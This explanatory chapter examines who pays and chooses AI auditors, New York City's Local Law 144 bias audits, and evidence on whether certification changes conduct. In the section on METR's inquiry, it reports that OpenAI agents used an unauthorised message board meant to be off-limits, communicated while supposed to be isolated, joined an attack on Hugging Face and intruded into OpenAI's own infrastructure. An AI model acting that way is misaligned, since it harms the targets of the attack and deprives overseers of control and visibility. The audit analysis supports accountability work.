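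Birhane and colleagues examined ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, three consultancies that audit algorithms. All three state public-spirited aims, such as detecting discrimination, but the researchers conclude that their audits are "subordinate to client needs" and primarily serve the clients, for example by protecting their reputations. The researchers worked mostly from the firms' websites and other public documents, and found little about the firms' methods. Their conclusion is a reasonable inference from who pays and who sets the terms, but nobody has rechecked the consultancies' findings as the engineers did in Gujarat.

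### An inquiry without a fee

METR took no payment for its 2026 inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the case shows what influence remains without a fee. METR discloses in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) reported that OpenAI's credits had paid for the inquiry into its own agents. Stan's description is fair, but the credits differed from a fee because METR used them up on the inquiry, mostly to analyse about 1,300 very long records of the agents' actions.

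The credits did affect which tool METR used. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on that model had taken part in the unauthorised message board where the attack was organised. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that an AI auditor is less independent if it shares a model with the system under audit, because the two may have the same blind spots. Adding copies of the model helps little. If *n* reviewers make errors with a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

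OpenAI's control over the inquiry's terms probably mattered more than the credits. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into its own infrastructure. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and ruled out others, such as how well the company's safeguards had worked. METR could publicly quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although its private report to OpenAI had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes.

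METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that evaluators who need access to a company's next model may soften their criticism of the current one.

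The case gives little reason to suspect that OpenAI obtained favourable answers. METR's published findings were that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI's influence is easier to see in the questions that METR couldn't pursue. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that for a thorough inquiry, investigators must be able to run every model involved and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model, and the agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

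### The case for auditors whom clients hire

Paid auditors can argue that outsiders often have too little access to do better. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that auditors with a contract can often examine a system before its release, while those without one usually have to wait until it is in use. They also conclude that an audit's goals, scope and communication can matter more to its effect than the type of auditor.

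This is a good argument for giving auditors access, but they can have access without being chosen by the client. The auditors in Gujarat's reformed system entered the same plants and took the same kinds of measurements as before. They had access because the regulator required the audit, and someone other than the plant paid them.

Auditors can also argue that their reputation keeps them honest, since a certificate from a discredited firm is worthless. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely someone is to discover a false report. Suppose an auditor who reports a serious fault will lose a client worth £100,000 in future fees, while hiding the fault carries a 2% chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor £2 million. The expected cost of hiding it is £40,000, so an auditor who cares only about money will hide it. If there is also a 20% chance of a backcheck that would certainly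 expose the fault, the expected cost rises to at least £400,000, and the same auditor will report it.

Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large firms, which have more to lose. But Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, and its reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts. An auditor has two reputations to protect, because buyers and regulators value strictness, but clients award the contracts and some of them look for leniency.

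### Changing who pays and who chooses

Lawmakers sometimes call auditors independent even though the companies being audited still hire them. Raji and colleagues note that the European Commission did this in its proposal for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which each platform would choose and pay its own auditor. The remedies below range from rules for auditors hired by the client to arrangements in which someone else chooses the auditor.

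| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality rules | The client | The client | The client can still move to a more lenient auditor |
| Ban on selling advice to audit clients | The client | The client | Small firms may not survive on audits alone |
| Compulsory rotation | The client, with a time limit | The client | Each new auditor has to learn the business, and may be more lenient |
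| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | AI companies | Companies can withdraw, or press for gentle auditors |
| Compulsory levy | An industry or independent body | All companies above a set size | Companies may dominate the body that spends the money |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, through premiums | Insurers may ignore harms that lead to no claims |
| Business customers | The customers | The customers | Each customer may wait for another to pay |
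| Regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers or the industry | Political pressure and a shortage of experts |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats client fees as a potential threat to a certifier's impartiality. It requires certifiers to identify and manage such threats and forbids them to sell advice on management systems. A certifier that has carried out a company's internal audits should normally wait two years before certifying the same system. ISO/IEC 42006 adds impartiality requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. These rules keep the interview vendor's auditors from checking their own firm's advice, but the vendor still chooses and pays the certifier. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose rating an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A separate organisation paid by the client scores 2. To score 3, the auditor must be appointed and paid by someone other than the client and have enforceable rights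 of access.

Brundage and colleagues want similar rules for auditors of frontier developers. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, people who move between a developer and an audit firm should wait before working on an audit, and no single client should supply a large part of an audit firm's income. Other fields often use 10% or 15% of yearly fees as the threshold for concern. To keep every client at or below 10%, a firm needs at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary, or that firms could take on other kinds of clients.

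A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. The top companies were then spending about $19 billion to $100 billion a year on capital, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would cover several AAL-2 audits, which cost $1 million or more each.

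They would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment. This is practical because those companies have the money and an existing organisation. The plan's weak point is that the companies might be able to stop contributing after a harsh report, which would threaten the whole fund's income as it now threatens a single auditor's. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how well a levy would work, because the researchers raised the money and the plants paid nothing.

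Koivula and Tlaie warn that insurers' interest in accurate audits is harder to use for general-purpose AI than for cars, because one failure could cause losses worldwide at once. They think insurers will reward good audits only if the law makes developers clearly liable for harm.

An auditor chosen by a regulator doesn't have to please the client to earn future fees, but this independence doesn't guarantee a good audit. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards institute NIST tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how errors varied between demographic groups. After outside researchers published such a comparison, NIST found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji and colleagues also compared ten third-party audit systems in other industries. In four, the regulator chose the auditor and relied on public inspectors.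 In the other six, the audited company chose and paid a private firm.

None of these payment models determines what the auditor may examine or publish. An auditor paid from a levy could still receive only the records the company selects, or have to let the company edit the report. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for standard contracts that protect access and reporting. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

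They have not recommended a payment model, because evidence on the alternatives is limited and nobody knows which would suit frontier AI. They want urgent research, and progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Their caution makes sense for audits of frontier developers, which take a long time, rely on a few experts, and may not measure the same thing from one auditor to the next. It is less convincing for interview software, because a second tester can repeat the measurements cheaply. A large public employer could try the Gujarat package on the vendors bidding for its next contract by assigning each one a tester at random, paying every tester the same adequate fee, and repeating a fifth of the tests without warning.

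## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Companies can usually decline an AI audit they expect to dislike. New York City took that choice away from employers that screen applicants with software when it began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. When the City Council passed the law in November 2021, there were no recognised standards for auditing hiring software, and nobody licensed the auditors.

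### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to *automated employment decision tools*, meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law covers early screening as well as the final decision, but not spreadsheets or junk mail filters.

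The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to decide what "substantially" means. It went through two drafts and two public hearings, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Under the final rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that uses interview software to invite whoever scores highest therefore needs an audit, while one that buys the same software but tells its recruiters to give the score and the CV equal weight does not.

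An employer that uses a covered tool must make sure that an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The vendor has no such duty, though it may commission an audit for its customers to use. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, rules out as an independent auditor anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a direct or a significant indirect financial interest in either company. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and the law does not require auditors to hold any qualification.

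The employer then posts a summary on its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category and the results. The employer doesn't have to send the city a copy. The employer must also tell candidates who live in New York, at least ten business days in advance, that a tool will assess them and which characteristics it considers. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

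The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, so one tool could cost the employer nearly $550,000 in a year. Failures to notify candidates would add to that.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who move on to the next stage. If 24% of women and 40% of men move on, the women's impact ratio is 0.24/0.40 = 0.60.

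Auditors have to calculate this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a disparity that comparing by sex or by race or ethnicity alone would miss. The hypothetical employer below has 500 applicants in each of four groups.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Ethnic group B | 40% | 24% | 32% |
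| Both groups | 35% | 32% | |

Women have an impact ratio of 0.91 compared with men (32/35), and group B has the same ratio compared with group A. But women in group B have a ratio of 0.60.

Many tools score people without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor can use the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but 15% of the men and only 5% of the women reach the top tenth, and the employer interviews only the top tenth. The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00, although the ratio of women's interview rate to men's would be 0.33.

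American regulators use the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or set any other pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60, keep using the tool and comply with this law, though other laws forbid discrimination. The audit therefore needn't end in the pass or fail that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* treats as essential.

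The figure can also mislead in both directions. It doesn't compare equally good candidates, as a test on matched interviews would. It can also be low by chance, and DCWP does not require statistical significance. If seven groups of 50 applicants all have a true selection rate of 20%, chance will typically give the most successful group a rate of about 28% and the least successful about 12%, a ratio well below four-fifths.

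Pooling can raise the impact ratio that an employer publishes. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from many users of the same tool, provided it contributed its own data. Suppose one employer selects 24% of its 1,000 female applicants and 40% of its 1,000 male applicants, a ratio of 0.60, and the other employers in the pool select 40% of 49,000 women and 40% of 49,000 men. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and every employer in the pool can publish it.

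Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They also don't have to examine age or disability, so an employer could obtain an audit showing no bias for interview software that marks down everyone who stammers.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

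Wright and colleagues found no audit report for about 95% of employers, but that doesn't show that all of them were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have emailed its notices to candidates. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have put the report where it is hard to find on its website, or have an audit it prefers to hide. Some of these reasons are lawful and some aren't, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation the researchers call *null compliance*. They also emailed the employers through Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law didn't apply to them.

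The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses, and the law was only a few months old. But the total hadn't grown much a year later. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put it at around 25 companies in September 2024, and reported that the city had not yet brought an enforcement action and that some employers had stopped using the tools.

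Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors were counting tools rather than ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to break the rule. Selective publication is still a likely part of the explanation. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

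An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, because a published ratio of 0.60 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue and for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination at work. Wright and colleagues suspect that some lawyers advise clients to risk the city's fine rather than publish. A year of maximum penalties under Local Law 144 would exceed the $365,000 that a company paid in 2023 in the EEOC's first settlement over a biased hiring algorithm. A private lawsuit could cost much more, but the low chance of having to pay the fine probably matters as much as its size.

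Even the published reports were of little use to applicants. Students looking for a report clicked through 19 pages on average, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought were audits actually were. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the companion study, is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Some carried out the audits, while others prepared companies for them or gave legal advice. The researchers invited 42 people, and the big consulting firms weren't yet offering these audits, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

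Auditors often had difficulty getting data. The law requires the employer to have an audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and some auditors couldn't get access because of non-disclosure agreements between the two. One had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Other clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and a few argued that they therefore couldn't be biased. DCWP forbids auditors from guessing these details, but interviewees said that people in the field still inferred them from names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up half the population.

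Auditors also found the law's definitions too loose. People who had followed the drafting blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow wording about tools that "substantially assist" a decision. The rules give so little guidance on choosing data that, as one auditor put it, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The same auditor objected to using the most successful group as the basis for comparison, because nobody knows which group that is before seeing the data. DCWP also changed the measure for scoring tools from the average to the median partway through, which delayed some audits.

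Clients who pressured auditors usually stopped short of demanding a false result. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. That claim is sometimes true, but a client that looks for mistakes only after a bad result will correct the errors that hurt its results and leave the ones that help. Another auditor described clients who shared very little until early results showed a problem, then gave full access.

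The interviewees disagreed on what an auditor is. Groves and colleagues sorted their work into four roles: preparing a company for an audit, conducting the audit, advising on how to fix the problems found, and certifying that someone else conducted the audit properly. Some firms combined several of these roles. One interviewee said working closely with clients on their data made for a better audit. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. The same two said preparing companies for audits was also better business. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the auditor, which DCWP's guidance rules out.

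The interviewees cited varied backgrounds as credentials, including software engineering, social statistics and occupational psychology. Nobody could say which of these was sufficient, because the law created the work several years before Britain, for example, began to define the skills it requires.

The Council had passed the law for job candidates, but they were rarely the auditors' main concern. One interviewee said the firm did care about candidates, but thought their needs were "so different from the needs of an enterprise" that the firm didn't have to satisfy both. This is an understandable position for a firm with paying clients.

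### The state checks the city

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

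These are possible violations, and one company may account for several. But all 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful ones. Neither count includes employers that should have published an audit and didn't. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, adds that DCWP had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

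DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and few came. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports two in two years. One reason may be that complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff test-called the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A deeper problem is that applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The notice is supposed to tell them, so an employer that skips both the audit and the notice is the least likely to face a complaint.

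DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because an agency that waits for complaints and misses most of them would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The accepted changes include clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, staff training, and closer checks of published audits with technical help, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits. DCWP would not commit to finding out why complaints were so rare, searching for violations beyond those complaints, or fully investigating the violations the Comptroller had identified.

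### A new commissioner in 2026

The shortage of resources has since eased. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It names algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's early interests and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The same investigators also handle hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions, so they will have to divide their time between those and hiring tools.

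Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a report on an October City Council hearing. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but it doesn't amend the audit requirement. Employers that also hire in Illinois have had to follow that state's AI rules since January.

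### Which faults belong to this law

A drafting fault lets employers decide whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however little the employer relies on it. Some employers would then have to audit tools that hardly affect their decisions, and employers would lose a reason to rely on the tools less. But outsiders could tell which employers must have an audit. A public register would also help them do this. The Gujarat researchers knew which plants had to be audited, so they could count the ones that skipped it, but nobody can make that count for New York's employers.

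DCWP's reliance on complaints seems to be more a fault of administration than of the law. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and seldom did. The law's text supports the Comptroller, at least on going to court, because it lets the city's lawyers sue to correct a violation and doesn't require that anyone complain first.

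The lack of a pass mark was also a choice. Wright and colleagues think even an arbitrary minimum would improve the law. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.60 would no longer comply. But a minimum would give auditors and clients a number to aim for, and results might cluster just above a minimum of 0.80, as Gujarat's pollution readings clustered just under the legal limit. Some fair tools would fail by chance when groups are small. A minimum would therefore work best with a required sample size and some repeat tests.

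Other difficulties would arise under almost any compulsory audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the New York law to illustrate three of them: how auditors get access to the system, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The city left most of this to the auditors. A better law could require vendors to hand over data, which New York could not easily do because most vendors are based elsewhere. But someone would still have to judge whether the data were complete.

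A law that makes companies publish evidence against themselves also gives them a reason not to look for it or not to show it. Legislators could shield employers from lawsuits over the audit results they publish. More employers would then publish but, as with the exemption in California's Senate Bill 813, those with the worst tools would benefit most, and the applicants they rejected would lose a way to seek compensation.

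One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed defended the city for going first, comparing the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the others. This argument has some merit, since auditors learn by auditing and few employers were buying bias audits voluntarily. But the city could have started by making employers register their tools and file their raw selection figures, because the audit's arithmetic, such as dividing 24 by 40, takes no expertise. Checking that employers have reported those figures completely and honestly is harder. An independent auditor is most needed for this work, yet the rules give very little guidance on how to do it.

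## Whether certification and audits change conduct

New York's audit reports show how often hiring tools selected men and women, but not whether any employer hires more fairly because of the audit. To find that out, a researcher would have to know what the employer would have done without the audit. The effect of a certificate is hard to measure for the same reason, but researchers have tried to estimate it for older standards on quality, pollution and workplace safety. Their results give some idea of what to expect from certification in AI.

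### Careful firms and empty procedures

Certified firms can perform better than uncertified ones mainly because of *selection*, meaning that the firms that seek certificates already differ from those that don't. Suppose certified vendors of interview software score people who stammer 3 points lower, on average, than equally good candidates, while uncertified vendors score them 7 points lower. Suppose also that a year earlier, before any vendor was certified, the gaps were 4 points and 7.5 points. The certified vendors improved by 1 point and the others by half a point, so certification probably accounts for only about half a point of the current 4-point difference between the groups, and most of the difference comes from selection.

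Selection can also make a certificate look less effective than it is. A firm with a bad record may want one to placate critics or inspectors. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, for example, workplace safety certificates were more common in industries with more accidents.

Researchers try to remove selection by *matching* each certified firm with an uncertified one that was similar beforehand in, for instance, size, industry and past performance. This works only for differences they can see. If a new chief executive seeks a certificate and replaces the dangerous machines in the same month, researchers who don't know about the machines will attribute the effect of replacing them to certification.

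The other obstacle is *decoupling*, in which a firm writes the required procedures but doesn't follow them. The interview vendor could write a procedure for handling complaints, show it to the auditors and then leave the complaints unread. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a much worse case, at a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom couldn't escape because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred, both clear violations of the standard. The auditors may have missed the violations, or the managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit.

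### What the older standards achieved

ISO 9001, the standard for managing quality, has the same basic design as ISO/IEC 42001. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, sales, workforces and average pay grew faster at adopters than at non-adopters. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

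The commercial gains are large enough to take seriously, though ambitious companies may be more likely both to adopt a standard and to grow. ISO 9001 is about quality, so the small change in injuries isn't a failure of the standard. It does show that better-organised firms don't automatically become much safer for their workers.

A fairer test of a standard is whether it improves what it covers. *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015) measured conduct at medical device factories using inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration, not the certifiers' own assessments. Factories that obtained the quality certificate early, before it was routine, complied significantly better than matched factories without it. But companies that seek a certificate only because customers require it, as happened with SOC 2 reports on data security, may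 put less effort into following the standard.

Some studies link ISO 14001, the standard for managing environmental effects, with lower energy use and emissions, while others find no relationship. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers for 12 years, 66 with a management system based on the standard and 50 without. After accounting for improvements the firms had made before adopting the system, it found no statistically significant differences in any of six environmental areas. With so few firms, it could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

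Decoupling may explain some of this conflict. In one comparison, facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate performed no better overall than those without. Among the certified facilities, only those that had implemented the standard well outperformed uncertified ones. An average can hide this difference. If a third of certified plants cut their pollution by 15% and the rest change nothing, the average cut is only 5%.

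This finding supports the standard's content more than its certificate, because a buyer who sees the certificate can't tell the two groups apart. The finding may also reflect another form of selection, since plants that implement a standard well may have better managers, who would have cut pollution anyway.

The clearest gains are in workplace safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. BSI, which sells such certificates, reports from an earlier version of the research that cases of injury and illness fell by 20% at certified American workplaces compared with a matched sample. Bureau Veritas, another certifier, reports that the researchers also found that safer organisations were more likely to seek the certificate. Certification therefore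 seems to improve safety even though the firms that seek it tend to be safer already.

*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result for 211 US-listed manufacturers. After certification, the firms did better than expected on safety, sales growth, productivity and profit. The gains were larger where operations were complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning a fault in one step quickly affects the next. If this carries over to AI, it would be encouraging for products assembled from several companies' components.

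Certification may improve safety more than it reduces pollution because employers lose money and working time to accidents, so preventing them benefits the company as well as its workers. Pollution mostly harms outsiders, and so do unfair interview scores. If this explanation is right, certification should do more to prevent an AI system's breakdowns, which annoy paying customers, than to prevent discrimination that applicants never discover. But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. In the Spanish firms, safety certification was only loosely related to accident rates, even though accidents cost Spanish employers money too.

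### When the evidence comes from auditors

An auditor may report fewer violations even when no fewer have occurred. Short and colleagues studied how much audit reports depend on who carries out the audit, using records from one of the world's largest auditors of factory working conditions. The records covered 16,795 audits from 2004 to 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors checked the factories against codes of conduct that multinational companies impose on their suppliers, covering matters such as child labour, pay, working hours and fire safety.

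Because every factory in the sample had at least two audits, the researchers could compare results from the same factory under different auditors. The auditing firm chose its teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, not by how many violations it expected. The better-trained teams are therefore unlikely to have been sent to worse factories, though random assignment would have been a stronger safeguard. Audits found an average of 6.5 violations.

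| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more of the firm's courses | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
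| The factory's fourth audit, compared with its first | 2.8 fewer |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not report a significantly different number of violations from teams that didn't. For anyone hiring AI auditors, this suggests asking about practical training in auditing before degrees.

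The researchers couldn't determine why the team's make-up mattered. Auditors they interviewed said that many factories have mostly female workers and male managers, that the women talk more openly to female auditors, and that some of the men find it hard to open up to women. A mixed team can get both groups to talk. Similarly, an AI audit team might learn more from a vendor's engineers and customer-support staff if it includes people each group will talk to.

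These differences can look like a change in conduct. Suppose a new team paid by the buyer conducts a factory's first audit, and a returning auditor paid by the factory conducts the next. The second audit should list about 12% fewer violations (1 − 0.92 × 0.96), or 5.7 instead of 6.5, even if nobody at the factory has changed anything. Conversely, if a certifier improves its auditor training, its clients may appear to have more violations than before.

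The analysis controlled for the auditors' measured characteristics, and the fall of 2.8 violations by the fourth audit is too large for those characteristics to explain. Factories may have fixed the faults that earlier audits exposed, or they may have learned what auditors look for. Unannounced visits found only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, and that difference could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against last-minute concealment, but a factory that keeps a second, false set of pay records can deceive auditors without notice of a visit.

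In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) start by questioning whether the codes and monitoring that companies set up to protect their reputations can raise labour standards at all. They identify several conditions that make improvement more likely, so improvement can't be taken for granted even in this long-established kind of audit.

### Which AI audits have visible results

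Birhane and colleagues made the widest comparison of the effects of AI audits. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies published from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from six other domains, and looked for documented consequences. They counted consequences generously, so media coverage of an overlooked harm could qualify.

| Domain | Documented consequences |
|---|---|
| Academia | Often unclear; media coverage and occasional changes to systems |
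| Journalism | Action by regulators, lawsuits and changes to systems |
| Civil society | Court victories, moratoriums and abandoned systems |
| Government | Fines and new standards |
| Law firms | Reversed decisions and disclosed contracts, mostly from one non-profit firm |
| Published corporate audits | Changes to practices and promises of further changes |
| Consultancies | Some influence on policy by ORCAA; otherwise unclear or unstated |

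Journalists had the most impact. Birhane and colleagues credit investigations by the American outlets ProPublica and The Markup with helping to end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an order stopping cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, where an algorithm had set the amounts. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, took on cases such as the one over the algorithm that graded school-leavers' A levels, and the authorities then abandoned that algorithm.

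Academics sometimes had similar effects. *Gender Shades*, an audit of facial analysis systems, led companies to improve their products, and another audit led to the withdrawal of a widely used collection of 80 million images. But in most academic work, researchers measured a fault without asking anyone to fix it. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts contained some form of the word "bias" and only 14% contained "accountability". Audits tended to have more effect when the auditors named a company and made specific demands.

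Birhane and colleagues may have undercounted the changes that commissioned audits led to, because they could count only what became public and these audits are usually confidential. One law firm they examined markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Suppose journalists carry out 10 audits, and 5 lead to changes that everyone can see. Consultancies carry out 100, and 50 lead to changes, but clients disclose only 2 of them. The two groups are equally effective, yet an outsider would count a success rate of 50% for the journalists and 2% for the consultancies.

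The samples also differ in other ways. Birhane and colleagues compared two of the most prominent outlets for this kind of journalism with three consultancies. Journalists often start from a tip about a suspected harm, so they examine systems with more faults to fix. A consultancy may work for a cautious company whose product has few faults, or may work on a product before its release, when fixing a fault attracts no news coverage.

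Companies also commissioned the corporate audits that were published, and those audits led to visible changes. This supports the idea that secrecy hides some of the effects of commissioned work. It can't show how many, because companies are more likely to publish an audit when they are happy to be seen acting on it. Similarly, outsiders know about the bug that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system, and about its repair, only because the evaluators could describe them.

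Confidentiality therefore weakens the case against commissioned audits, but it is not evidence that they work. A secret report may have led to a repair or been ignored. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors inside a company can struggle to persuade the people in charge to act on their findings. To test whether commissioned audits lead to repairs, auditors could publish the number of serious faults they reported each year and how many their clients had fixed after six months, without naming the clients. A second tester would need to check a sample of the claimed repairs, since both auditor and client would want the figure to look good.

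### A literature of proposals

Academic research on AI audits can't yet make up for the missing commercial evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on auditing AI systems together with their components and surroundings. About two-thirds of these were proposals, so only about 20 could provide much evidence about audits in practice.

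Even those 20 may offer little evidence about certification. Nearly three-quarters of the 58 documents took an internal approach to auditing, and hardly any cited a standard. Only about two resulted in a standard or certification, and such certification was usually hypothetical. About a third ended in a definite outcome such as a pass or fail.

The review covers one kind of audit and draws mainly on academic databases, which the researchers searched in November 2024, so it probably misses much of what commercial certifiers do. It is still good evidence that the field has spent more effort designing audits than finding out what they achieve. The review recommends studying how practitioners adopt, use and resist audits.

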